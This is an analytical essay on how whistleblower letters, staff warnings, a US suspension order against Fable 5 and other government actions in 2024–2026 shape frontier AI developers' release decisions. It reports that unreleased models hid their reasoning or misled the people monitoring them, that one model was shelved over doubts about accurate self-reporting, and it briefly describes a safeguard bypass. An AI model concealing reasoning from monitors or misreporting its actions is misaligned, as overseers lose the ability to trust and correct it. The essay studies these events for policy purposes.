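Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that doesn't make his warning less credible, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. His warning was a judgement about the company, and rivals could learn little from it about any particular model.

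The exit agreements were the more useful discovery because they showed that former employees had been staying quiet under threat of losing their equity. Their silence should not have reassured anyone.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from activity that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The letter contained no test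 results, but it showed that staff might have other warnings they had not made public.

A month later, *The Washington Post* reported, citing people at OpenAI, that the company had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Rivals could use this report to judge the quality of the evidence behind the release. If hurried tests are right 60% of the time instead of 70%, a rival that sees a release based on them should multiply its odds that the risk is acceptable by 1.5 instead of 2.3. But the insiders did not claim that the tests had gone badly, so this was not a case of managers overriding an alarming result.

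### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In early 2026, staff were already issuing public warnings as they left AI companies. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at several companies who spoke out in February, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry.

More than 1,100 people had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" when it was published in July. Unusually, senior managers signed it alongside their staff. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, build safeguards and strengthen oversight. They also warned that competitive pressure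 makes it hard for any company to do this alone.

Nobody disclosed a test result here either, but the remark about pressure could weaken a cascade. If rivals come to believe that the second developer in the worked example released because of competition, and would have done so regardless of its test results, the public belief after two releases should be 0.70, not 0.845. The third developer would then use its own tests, and no cascade would start.

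The signatories did not say this about any specific release, though. Adding a name to a list of 1,100 carries little risk, and an executive who wants a slowdown that also binds competitors has a commercial reason to sign. Most rivals learned little about the risk from the statement, but it let each of them see that the others were publicly willing to discuss slowing down, which may matter more for coordination than for learning.

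### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

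Coxon seems unlikely to have acted out of spite, since he had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and still described its efforts as sincere. He had also worked at both companies, so he could compare them as few insiders can.

He mostly reported how people on the inside thought and talked. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a long translation of his posts, which say that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to get there first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

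According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a researcher who left Anthropic over fears of "uncontrolled" AI said that events could already be out of control by the end of 2027. His forecasts were opinion, and he did not publish documents or describe a dangerous result that a rival could look for in its own models.

Anthropic did not comment immediately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

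Hubinger's probability is a personal estimate, and other experts give very different ones. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence because he runs the work in question and the statement reflects badly on his employer. Both remarks concern systems far more capable than the models on sale in September, so a rival could fully believe them and still think its next release was safe.

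Coxon's account also counts against the cascade hypothesis, at least for Anthropic. If he is right, rivals' releases had not reassured his colleagues there, who carried on because they expected others to do worse. His description of OpenAI is more consistent with a cascade, although people can underestimate a danger without copying anyone.

### The Axios report of 24 November

In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* summarises the main factual claim, which is that in tests some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that keeping the models under control had been difficult and sometimes impossible.

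The claim about hidden reasoning was the most useful part for rivals. If a model disguises its reasoning, evaluators who rely on reading that reasoning have less cause to trust reassuring results. A rival could check its own models for the same behaviour, but it would have to start almost from nothing because the published accounts give no rates of concealment or details of the tests.

Staff disagreed about what to do. Business Today reports that some thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These are opinions, but widespread distrust among staff would be a reason to doubt a company's assurances.

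The report has two dozen sources, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and a reporter could probably find that many worried employees whether or not the risk was acceptable. Sources at the same company may also have seen the same few tests. For a rival counting independent evidence, the report is closer to two warnings, one from each company, than to 24.

Some of this information was already public. Anthropic had disclosed its unreleased Model 2 in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because of doubts about whether the model reported its actions accurately.

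OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. In the replies as other outlets relayed them, neither company disputed the account of how the models behaved.

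The staff were warning about models their companies had not released. Their warnings did not show managers overriding bad results to launch. If anything, rivals learned that two competitors had worrying evidence and were holding back for now, which in the cascade model is a reason for caution.

Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

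### What the law protects

The California Legislature's SB 53 contains whistleblower rules written for AI and also requires developers to report incidents. The European Union has a general whistleblower law that also covers AI, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is pending in Congress. The three differ on who can speak, and above all on whether anyone may speak to the public.

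| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force | Pending | In force |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
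| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's rules for developers | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

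California's protection would probably not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining, not on managing the risk of incidents. It also does not cover posts on X or conversations with reporters. Large developers must give employees who qualify an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a public safety claim is false can report it to the attorney general.

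As with incident reports, rivals would see only an anonymised yearly summary, which the attorney general must produce from 2027.

Only the EU directive offers real protection for going public. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A worker can go to the press if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. But she must have reasonable grounds to think a breach of EU law is involved. Each member state applies the directive through its own courts, and it may give little help to someone employed in San Francisco.

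In the rest of the United States, protection is patchy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That could help someone at Anthropic, whose shares were trading by November, but only if the company had misrepresented the danger to investors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government might have had no clear protection.

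The federal bill would fill much of this gap because it covers serious dangers even where no law forbids them. An employee who won her case would get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no financial reward, unlike the US programme for reporting securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley, its sponsor, tried to speed it through in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November.

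Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on that bill failed in July and that debate had not started by early November. A separate House bill might replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the House bill's backers hoped for a committee hearing in November.

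Coxon posted on X, and the sources for the November report spoke to journalists. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect disclosures made in these ways, so an insider in the United States who wants rival developers to hear her warning has good reason to stay anonymous or leave out the details. Either choice makes the warning weaker evidence. Better protection would make speaking out less risky, so an opinion offered without evidence would count for somewhat less. But it would also make it safer for employees to hand over documents under their own names. Under the federal bill, they could take those documents to Congress, and a public hearing there would let every developer see the evidence at once.

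## Government warnings and government orders

A government can show evidence to every developer at once, for example in a congressional hearing. It can also forbid a release, which insiders and outside evaluators cannot do.

A government warning affects a release by changing what developers believe about the risk, while an order requires them to comply whatever they believe. Developers under an order may stop a release without going back to their test results, so the stop does not show that a cascade has broken.

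An order can leave rivals with less evidence than they would have had without it. Suppose a warning in the worked example has left the public belief at 0.70, so that the next developer's decision would again reveal whether its tests were reassuring. If the government orders that developer to hold back, the others learn nothing about its tests and the public belief stays at 0.70. A voluntary hold would have lowered it to 0.50, so rivals who mistake the order for the developer's own choice will become too pessimistic.

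Rivals may still learn something from the order about what the government knows. How much they learn depends on how often the government would issue such an order if the risk were acceptable.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In May 2026, the White House was drafting an executive order under which companies would voluntarily share advanced models with the government before launch. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one version gave the government up to 90 days, while some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". The version he issued on 2 June asked companies to submit models 30 days before release, but nobody had yet set up a process for this.

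Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

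The export-control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* called it unprecedented for a government to ban a domestic company's advanced model outright.

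The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed it was Amazon's bypass, which it described as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

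Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but some outside experts agreed with the company. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken with technical staff involved, did not think the findings were unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

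The government may have had a more serious reason. Fortune (2026) cited a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted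 the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What rivals could learn from the order

On 12 June, a rival could see that the US government thought Fable 5 dangerous enough to act against, but not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials judge models only on technical evidence, and order a withdrawal 60% of the time if the risk is unacceptable and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. The order then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which is enough to break the cascade. If there is also a 30% chance that officials would act against this company whatever the evidence, the two probabilities rise to 72% and 37%, and the ratio falls to 1.9. The public belief that the risk is acceptable then drops from 0.845 to 0.74, and the cascade continues.

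Rivals had some grounds for suspecting a political motive. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic and had ended all the company's government contracts. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had probably added to officials' frustration by releasing Fable 5 before the review process was ready. But the White House asked OpenAI to restrict a model later the same month, which suggests that officials were also worried about what the models could do.

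If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, and the bypass was the government's only reason for the order, then the order was weak evidence that the risk was unacceptable, even if the government had no political motive. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses. A determined tester would therefore probably find one whether or not the risk was acceptable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be far stronger evidence. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

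Rivals could check some of this themselves, because Anthropic had described the technique and named other models that produced the same results. But they got this information from the company the order had shut down, and the government published nothing comparable.

After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the government had published even rough scores like these with its order, other developers would have known whether to search their own models for the same weakness.

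The order may also have made companies less willing to disclose alarming results. Anthropic had spent two months telling the public how dangerous its Mythos models were, and The Decoder remarked that a company that does this should not be surprised when the government believes it. If developers expect such results to bring an order, they have a reason to keep them private. Rivals should then be less reassured by a company's silence.

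### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, CNN reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

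OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. In its launch announcement, it said that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and that it was restricting access at their request. It also said that such government control should not become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported. CNA quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". According to Quartz, the general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

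This was formally a request, but a company would find it hard to refuse a government that had just shut down a competitor's best product. CNN's source said OpenAI agreed because it saw the restriction as a path to a public launch. Rivals therefore shouldn't treat the restricted launch as a sign that OpenAI's own tests had worried it.

The comparison with Mythos was more useful to rivals because it concerned a specific capability and meant that a second company now had a model at that level, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 had already suggested in May. OpenAI supported it by saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had improved most in cybersecurity. But the comparison with Mythos came from an anonymous source, not an official assessment, so rivals had no scores to compare with their own.

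Developers also had trouble working out who was in charge. The request to OpenAI came from the White House, while the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it did not give approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

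### Approval as a reassuring signal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a different position from that official. When he lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

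If rivals took the approval to mean only that the order had been a mistake, the public belief would return from 0.74 to 0.845. If they also counted CAISI's tests as a new reassuring result, the belief would rise above 0.845, and the cascade would be harder to break than it was before the order.

They had reasons to give it less weight. CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards, if Anthropic relayed it correctly, implies that Fable 5 was already well protected on 12 June. Either the order was a mistake or officials had another reason for it. If they had another reason, a good result on the safeguards doesn't settle the matter.

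The approval was also partly a bargain. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for future models. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and computing power for their research. These promises may reduce the risk from later models, but they provide little information about Fable 5.

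A government that wants its country's companies to lead the world will probably approve most of the models they submit. Suppose it approves 95% of models whose risk is acceptable and 80% of models whose risk is unacceptable. An approval then raises the public belief that a model's risk is acceptable only from 0.845 to 0.87. A refusal would break the cascade, because it is four times as likely when the risk is unacceptable as when it is acceptable.

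The approval also concerned Anthropic's safeguards specifically. Rivals could learn from it that a model as capable as Fable 5 can be acceptable behind Anthropic's classifiers, but a rival with weaker classifiers would need its own tests.

Regular approvals could also lead developers to rely on one agency's verdict and test less carefully themselves. The agency would then in effect be a fashion leader, whose decisions others copy, and an early approval from it could start a cascade.

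### Warnings without orders

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is a warning with no legal force. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries. It summarises published research, including evidence that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and makes no policy recommendations. Developers can check all its reasoning, but they had probably seen most of the evidence already, so it should have changed their beliefs little. However, it ensured that each developer knew the others had access to the same summary.

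On 22 June, ten days after the Fable 5 order, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of the leading models to become widely available within the year, whatever developers did to restrict them. It also noted that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources.

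The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) is closer to a single source than to five independent warnings, because its five signatories share intelligence and signed the same text. It urges the leaders of organisations to strengthen basic security and reduce their exposure, but gives no advice about whether to release a model.

A developer might even conclude from the warning that its own release is acceptable, because one more release adds less danger if attackers will have these abilities within months anyway. The agencies were warning about the overall threat, not estimating how much harm a particular model would add.

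In December, three US government cybersecurity agencies, including the NSA, warned that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that Anthropic had published a theoretical weakness in lattice cryptography, a method of protecting sensitive data, a few days earlier. It was unclear whether the agencies meant this work. The NSA referred to more than one company, and it left the government's lattice-based standards unchanged.

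OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies publicly supported the government's advice to adopt newer encryption. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. He said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details.

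A developer that had made no such discovery now knew that several competitors had, and that its own models might soon be able to do the same. It could not test for this without the details. The secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a weakness in encryption before users have upgraded would help attackers. But the public part of the warning told the companies that had supplied the discoveries little new, and the advice was again about defences, not releases.

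### Contradictory signals from Washington

Trump postponed a voluntary review because it might obstruct companies, and 22 days later his administration issued its order against Fable 5. The contradiction continued into the autumn. In September, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) pointed out that Trump was loudly opposing AI regulation while his administration vetted new models under an unpublished framework. That month Trump rejected calls to slow AI down and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that he still did not share experts' fears of losing control of AI and maintained that its development could not be held back.

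These statements are poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. Trump mainly argued that the United States must stay ahead of China and everyone else, and he would probably have argued this whether or not the risk was acceptable. A developer that reasons carefully should not change its estimate of the danger because of the statements.

A company has less to lose by holding a model back if it expects the government to hold back its rivals too. When the president rules out a slowdown, the company has to assume that its rivals will go ahead, so it has more to lose by holding back alone. It might therefore change its plans even though the evidence about risk is the same.

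Developers also had to guess whether the president's words or his officials' actions better predicted what the government would do next, and the accord didn't settle this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, six companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also aimed to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor might well find something alarming, but the published commitments don't require a company to tell its rivals.

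### What governments know and what they publish

A government could in principle warn developers better than anyone else, because it can see test results that they cannot see from each other. Suppose that after the two releases in the worked example, four more developers release regardless of their tests. If an agency has received all four sets of results and announces that three were worrying and one was reassuring, the public belief falls from 0.845 to 0.50, and the next developer relies entirely on its own tests. If all four were worrying, the announcement reverses the cascade. Neither announcement requires new tests, because the developers already had the results.

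Intelligence agencies may also learn who is misusing a model, which the developer may not know. The reported suspicion about a Chinese-linked group would have been evidence of this kind. But outsiders cannot judge classified evidence, so a rival developer must rely on the government's record. A government that has issued a mistaken order will find it harder to persuade developers the next time.

Officials also need people who can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre then had no permanent leader. It had also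 stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the centre might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. Rivals would have to allow for both possibilities. If the centre were under political pressure to reassure, its approvals would be less convincing and its warnings more so.

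Britain's AISI published its cyber results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the number of attempts and the limits of the exercises. Other developers could compare their own models with those figures, which they could not do with the Fable 5 order. However, AISI depends on companies and governments to allow it access to models, and that access may become harder to get. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

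Nobody outside could answer him, because the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had completed it in August but had not published it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to hand over key documents. It remained unclear even which models the framework covers.

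The EU's AI Act sets out a comparable power openly. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Because the legal standard is published, rivals know what kind of finding could lead to an order and can infer something from the order itself. They would still need the test results behind it to find out whether their own models had the same fault.

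## What developers released after the disclosures

If a disclosure made developers more cautious, their next models should have come out later than usual or not at all. The table gives the dates for 14 of the main disclosures between February 2023 and November 2026. It lists the next leading model from the company concerned and from each of its main rivals, with the number of days since the disclosure in brackets. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models but includes restricted releases.

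| Disclosure | Next release by the developer concerned | Next releases by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Feb 2023: Bing's threatening conversations | OpenAI: GPT-4, 14 Mar (26) | Meta: LLaMA, 24 Feb (8); Anthropic: Claude, 14 Mar (26); Google: Bard, 21 Mar (33) |
| 4 Jun 2024: "Right to Warn" letter | OpenAI: o1-preview, 12 Sep (100) | Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun (16); Meta: Llama 3.1, 23 Jul (49); xAI: Grok-2, 13 Aug (70) |
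| 29 Apr 2025: GPT-4o update withdrawn | OpenAI: o3-pro, 10 Jun (42) | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 6 May (7); Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 22 May (23) |
| 22 May 2025: Opus 4 might help novices build bioweapons | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, same day (0) | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 5 Jun (14); OpenAI: o3-pro, 10 Jun (19); xAI: Grok 4, 9 Jul (48) |
| 8 Jul 2025: Grok's antisemitic posts | xAI: Grok 4, 9 Jul (1) | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 Aug (24); Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug (28); OpenAI: GPT-5, 7 Aug (30) |
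| 7 Apr 2026: Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities | Anthropic: Fable 5, 9 Jun (63) | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, by the end of May (54 at most) |
| 12 Jun 2026: US order against Fable 5 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul (42) | OpenAI: GPT-5.6, restricted 26 Jun (14), general 9 Jul (27) |
| 21 Jul 2026: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (44) | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul (3), then Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (42); xAI: Grok 4.6, 12 Aug (22); Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (72); DeepSeek: V4 Pro (day uncertain) |
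| 30 Jul 2026: Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic: Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (33) | xAI: Grok 4.6, 12 Aug (13); OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (35); Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (63) |
| 7 Aug 2026: Astra may be Critical | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (27) | xAI: Grok 4.6, 12 Aug (5); Anthropic: Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (25); Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (55) |
| 8 Sep 2026: Coxon's resignation | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep (14) | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (23); OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (70) |
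| 18 Sep 2026: Google's three breaches | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (13) | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep (4); OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (60) |
| 28 Sep 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (50) | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 1 Oct (3); Anthropic: Fable 5.2, 9 Nov (42) |
| 5 Nov 2026: METR on Anthropic's acceleration | Anthropic: Fable 5.2, 9 Nov (4) | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (12); Google: Gemini 4 Neon, 18 Nov (13) |

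The Mythos row lists Anthropic's first public model of the same class. Opus 4.7, which belongs to a less capable line, was already on sale by May.

### The usual pace

After at least 13 of the 14 disclosures, at least one leading developer released a model within 16 days. This doesn't show that developers were indifferent to the disclosures. There are several leading developers and they all release models often, so a short wait would be normal even if a disclosure had slowed one of them.

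Epoch AI has measured how quickly new models overtake each other on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest in that period, for just over three months.

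Developers release leading models more often than the lead changes, because many of these models never reach first place. If five developers each independently released one every seven weeks, there would be a release about every ten days. Between 21 July and 18 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released ten leading models, or one every 12 days. The industry therefore did not obviously slow down after the Hugging Face breach.

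A fairer test is how long the company concerned took to release its next model after the disclosure. The average in the table is 33 days. If a developer releases a model every seven weeks, the average wait from a random point in that cycle should be about 25 days, so these companies may have slowed down slightly.

The comparison is rough, partly because some disclosures came at launches rather than at random times. The wait for Opus 4 is zero because Anthropic announced the finding and the model together. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that an earlier promise might have delayed the release. In 2023, Anthropic had committed that before it reached the safety level Opus 4 required, it would define the next, stricter level, including its early-warning tests. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced this promise.

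The 14 rows also overlap, so they are not separate tests. Nine of the disclosures fall between April and November 2026, about one every four weeks, so almost any release in those months would have followed a disclosure fairly closely. Gemini 4 Argon appears in six rows.

### The releases that were late

OpenAI released o1-preview 100 days after the "Right to Warn" letter, but the letter probably had little to do with the timing. The company had launched GPT-4o three weeks before the letter, so no new flagship was due.

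Anthropic's delay with Mythos was more clearly deliberate, and longer than the table suggests. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' critical history of Anthropic's warnings, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. That would mean the hold began about two months before Anthropic announced the model's existence. Amodei thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

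OpenAI also slowed down in the autumn. It released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. Customers would have had a new flagship sooner if OpenAI had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in between.

In both cases, the company acted on evidence about its own model. No rival in the table is known to have held a model back because of another company's disclosure. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI restricted two weeks after the order against Fable 5, but at the government's request.

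Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, after its review had identified all three of the company's own breaches, and published the findings six days later. It may well have judged that a badly configured test was no reason to delay a finished product, but rivals saw the launch before they could read the findings.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

By late November, Anthropic was slowing down in several ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced what his company had done. He argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry had to go slowly enough to get through this period safely.

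Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The two main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

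The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. He set no date for the pause to end.

Anthropic had restricted one frontier model inside the company as well, delaying full deployment there while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

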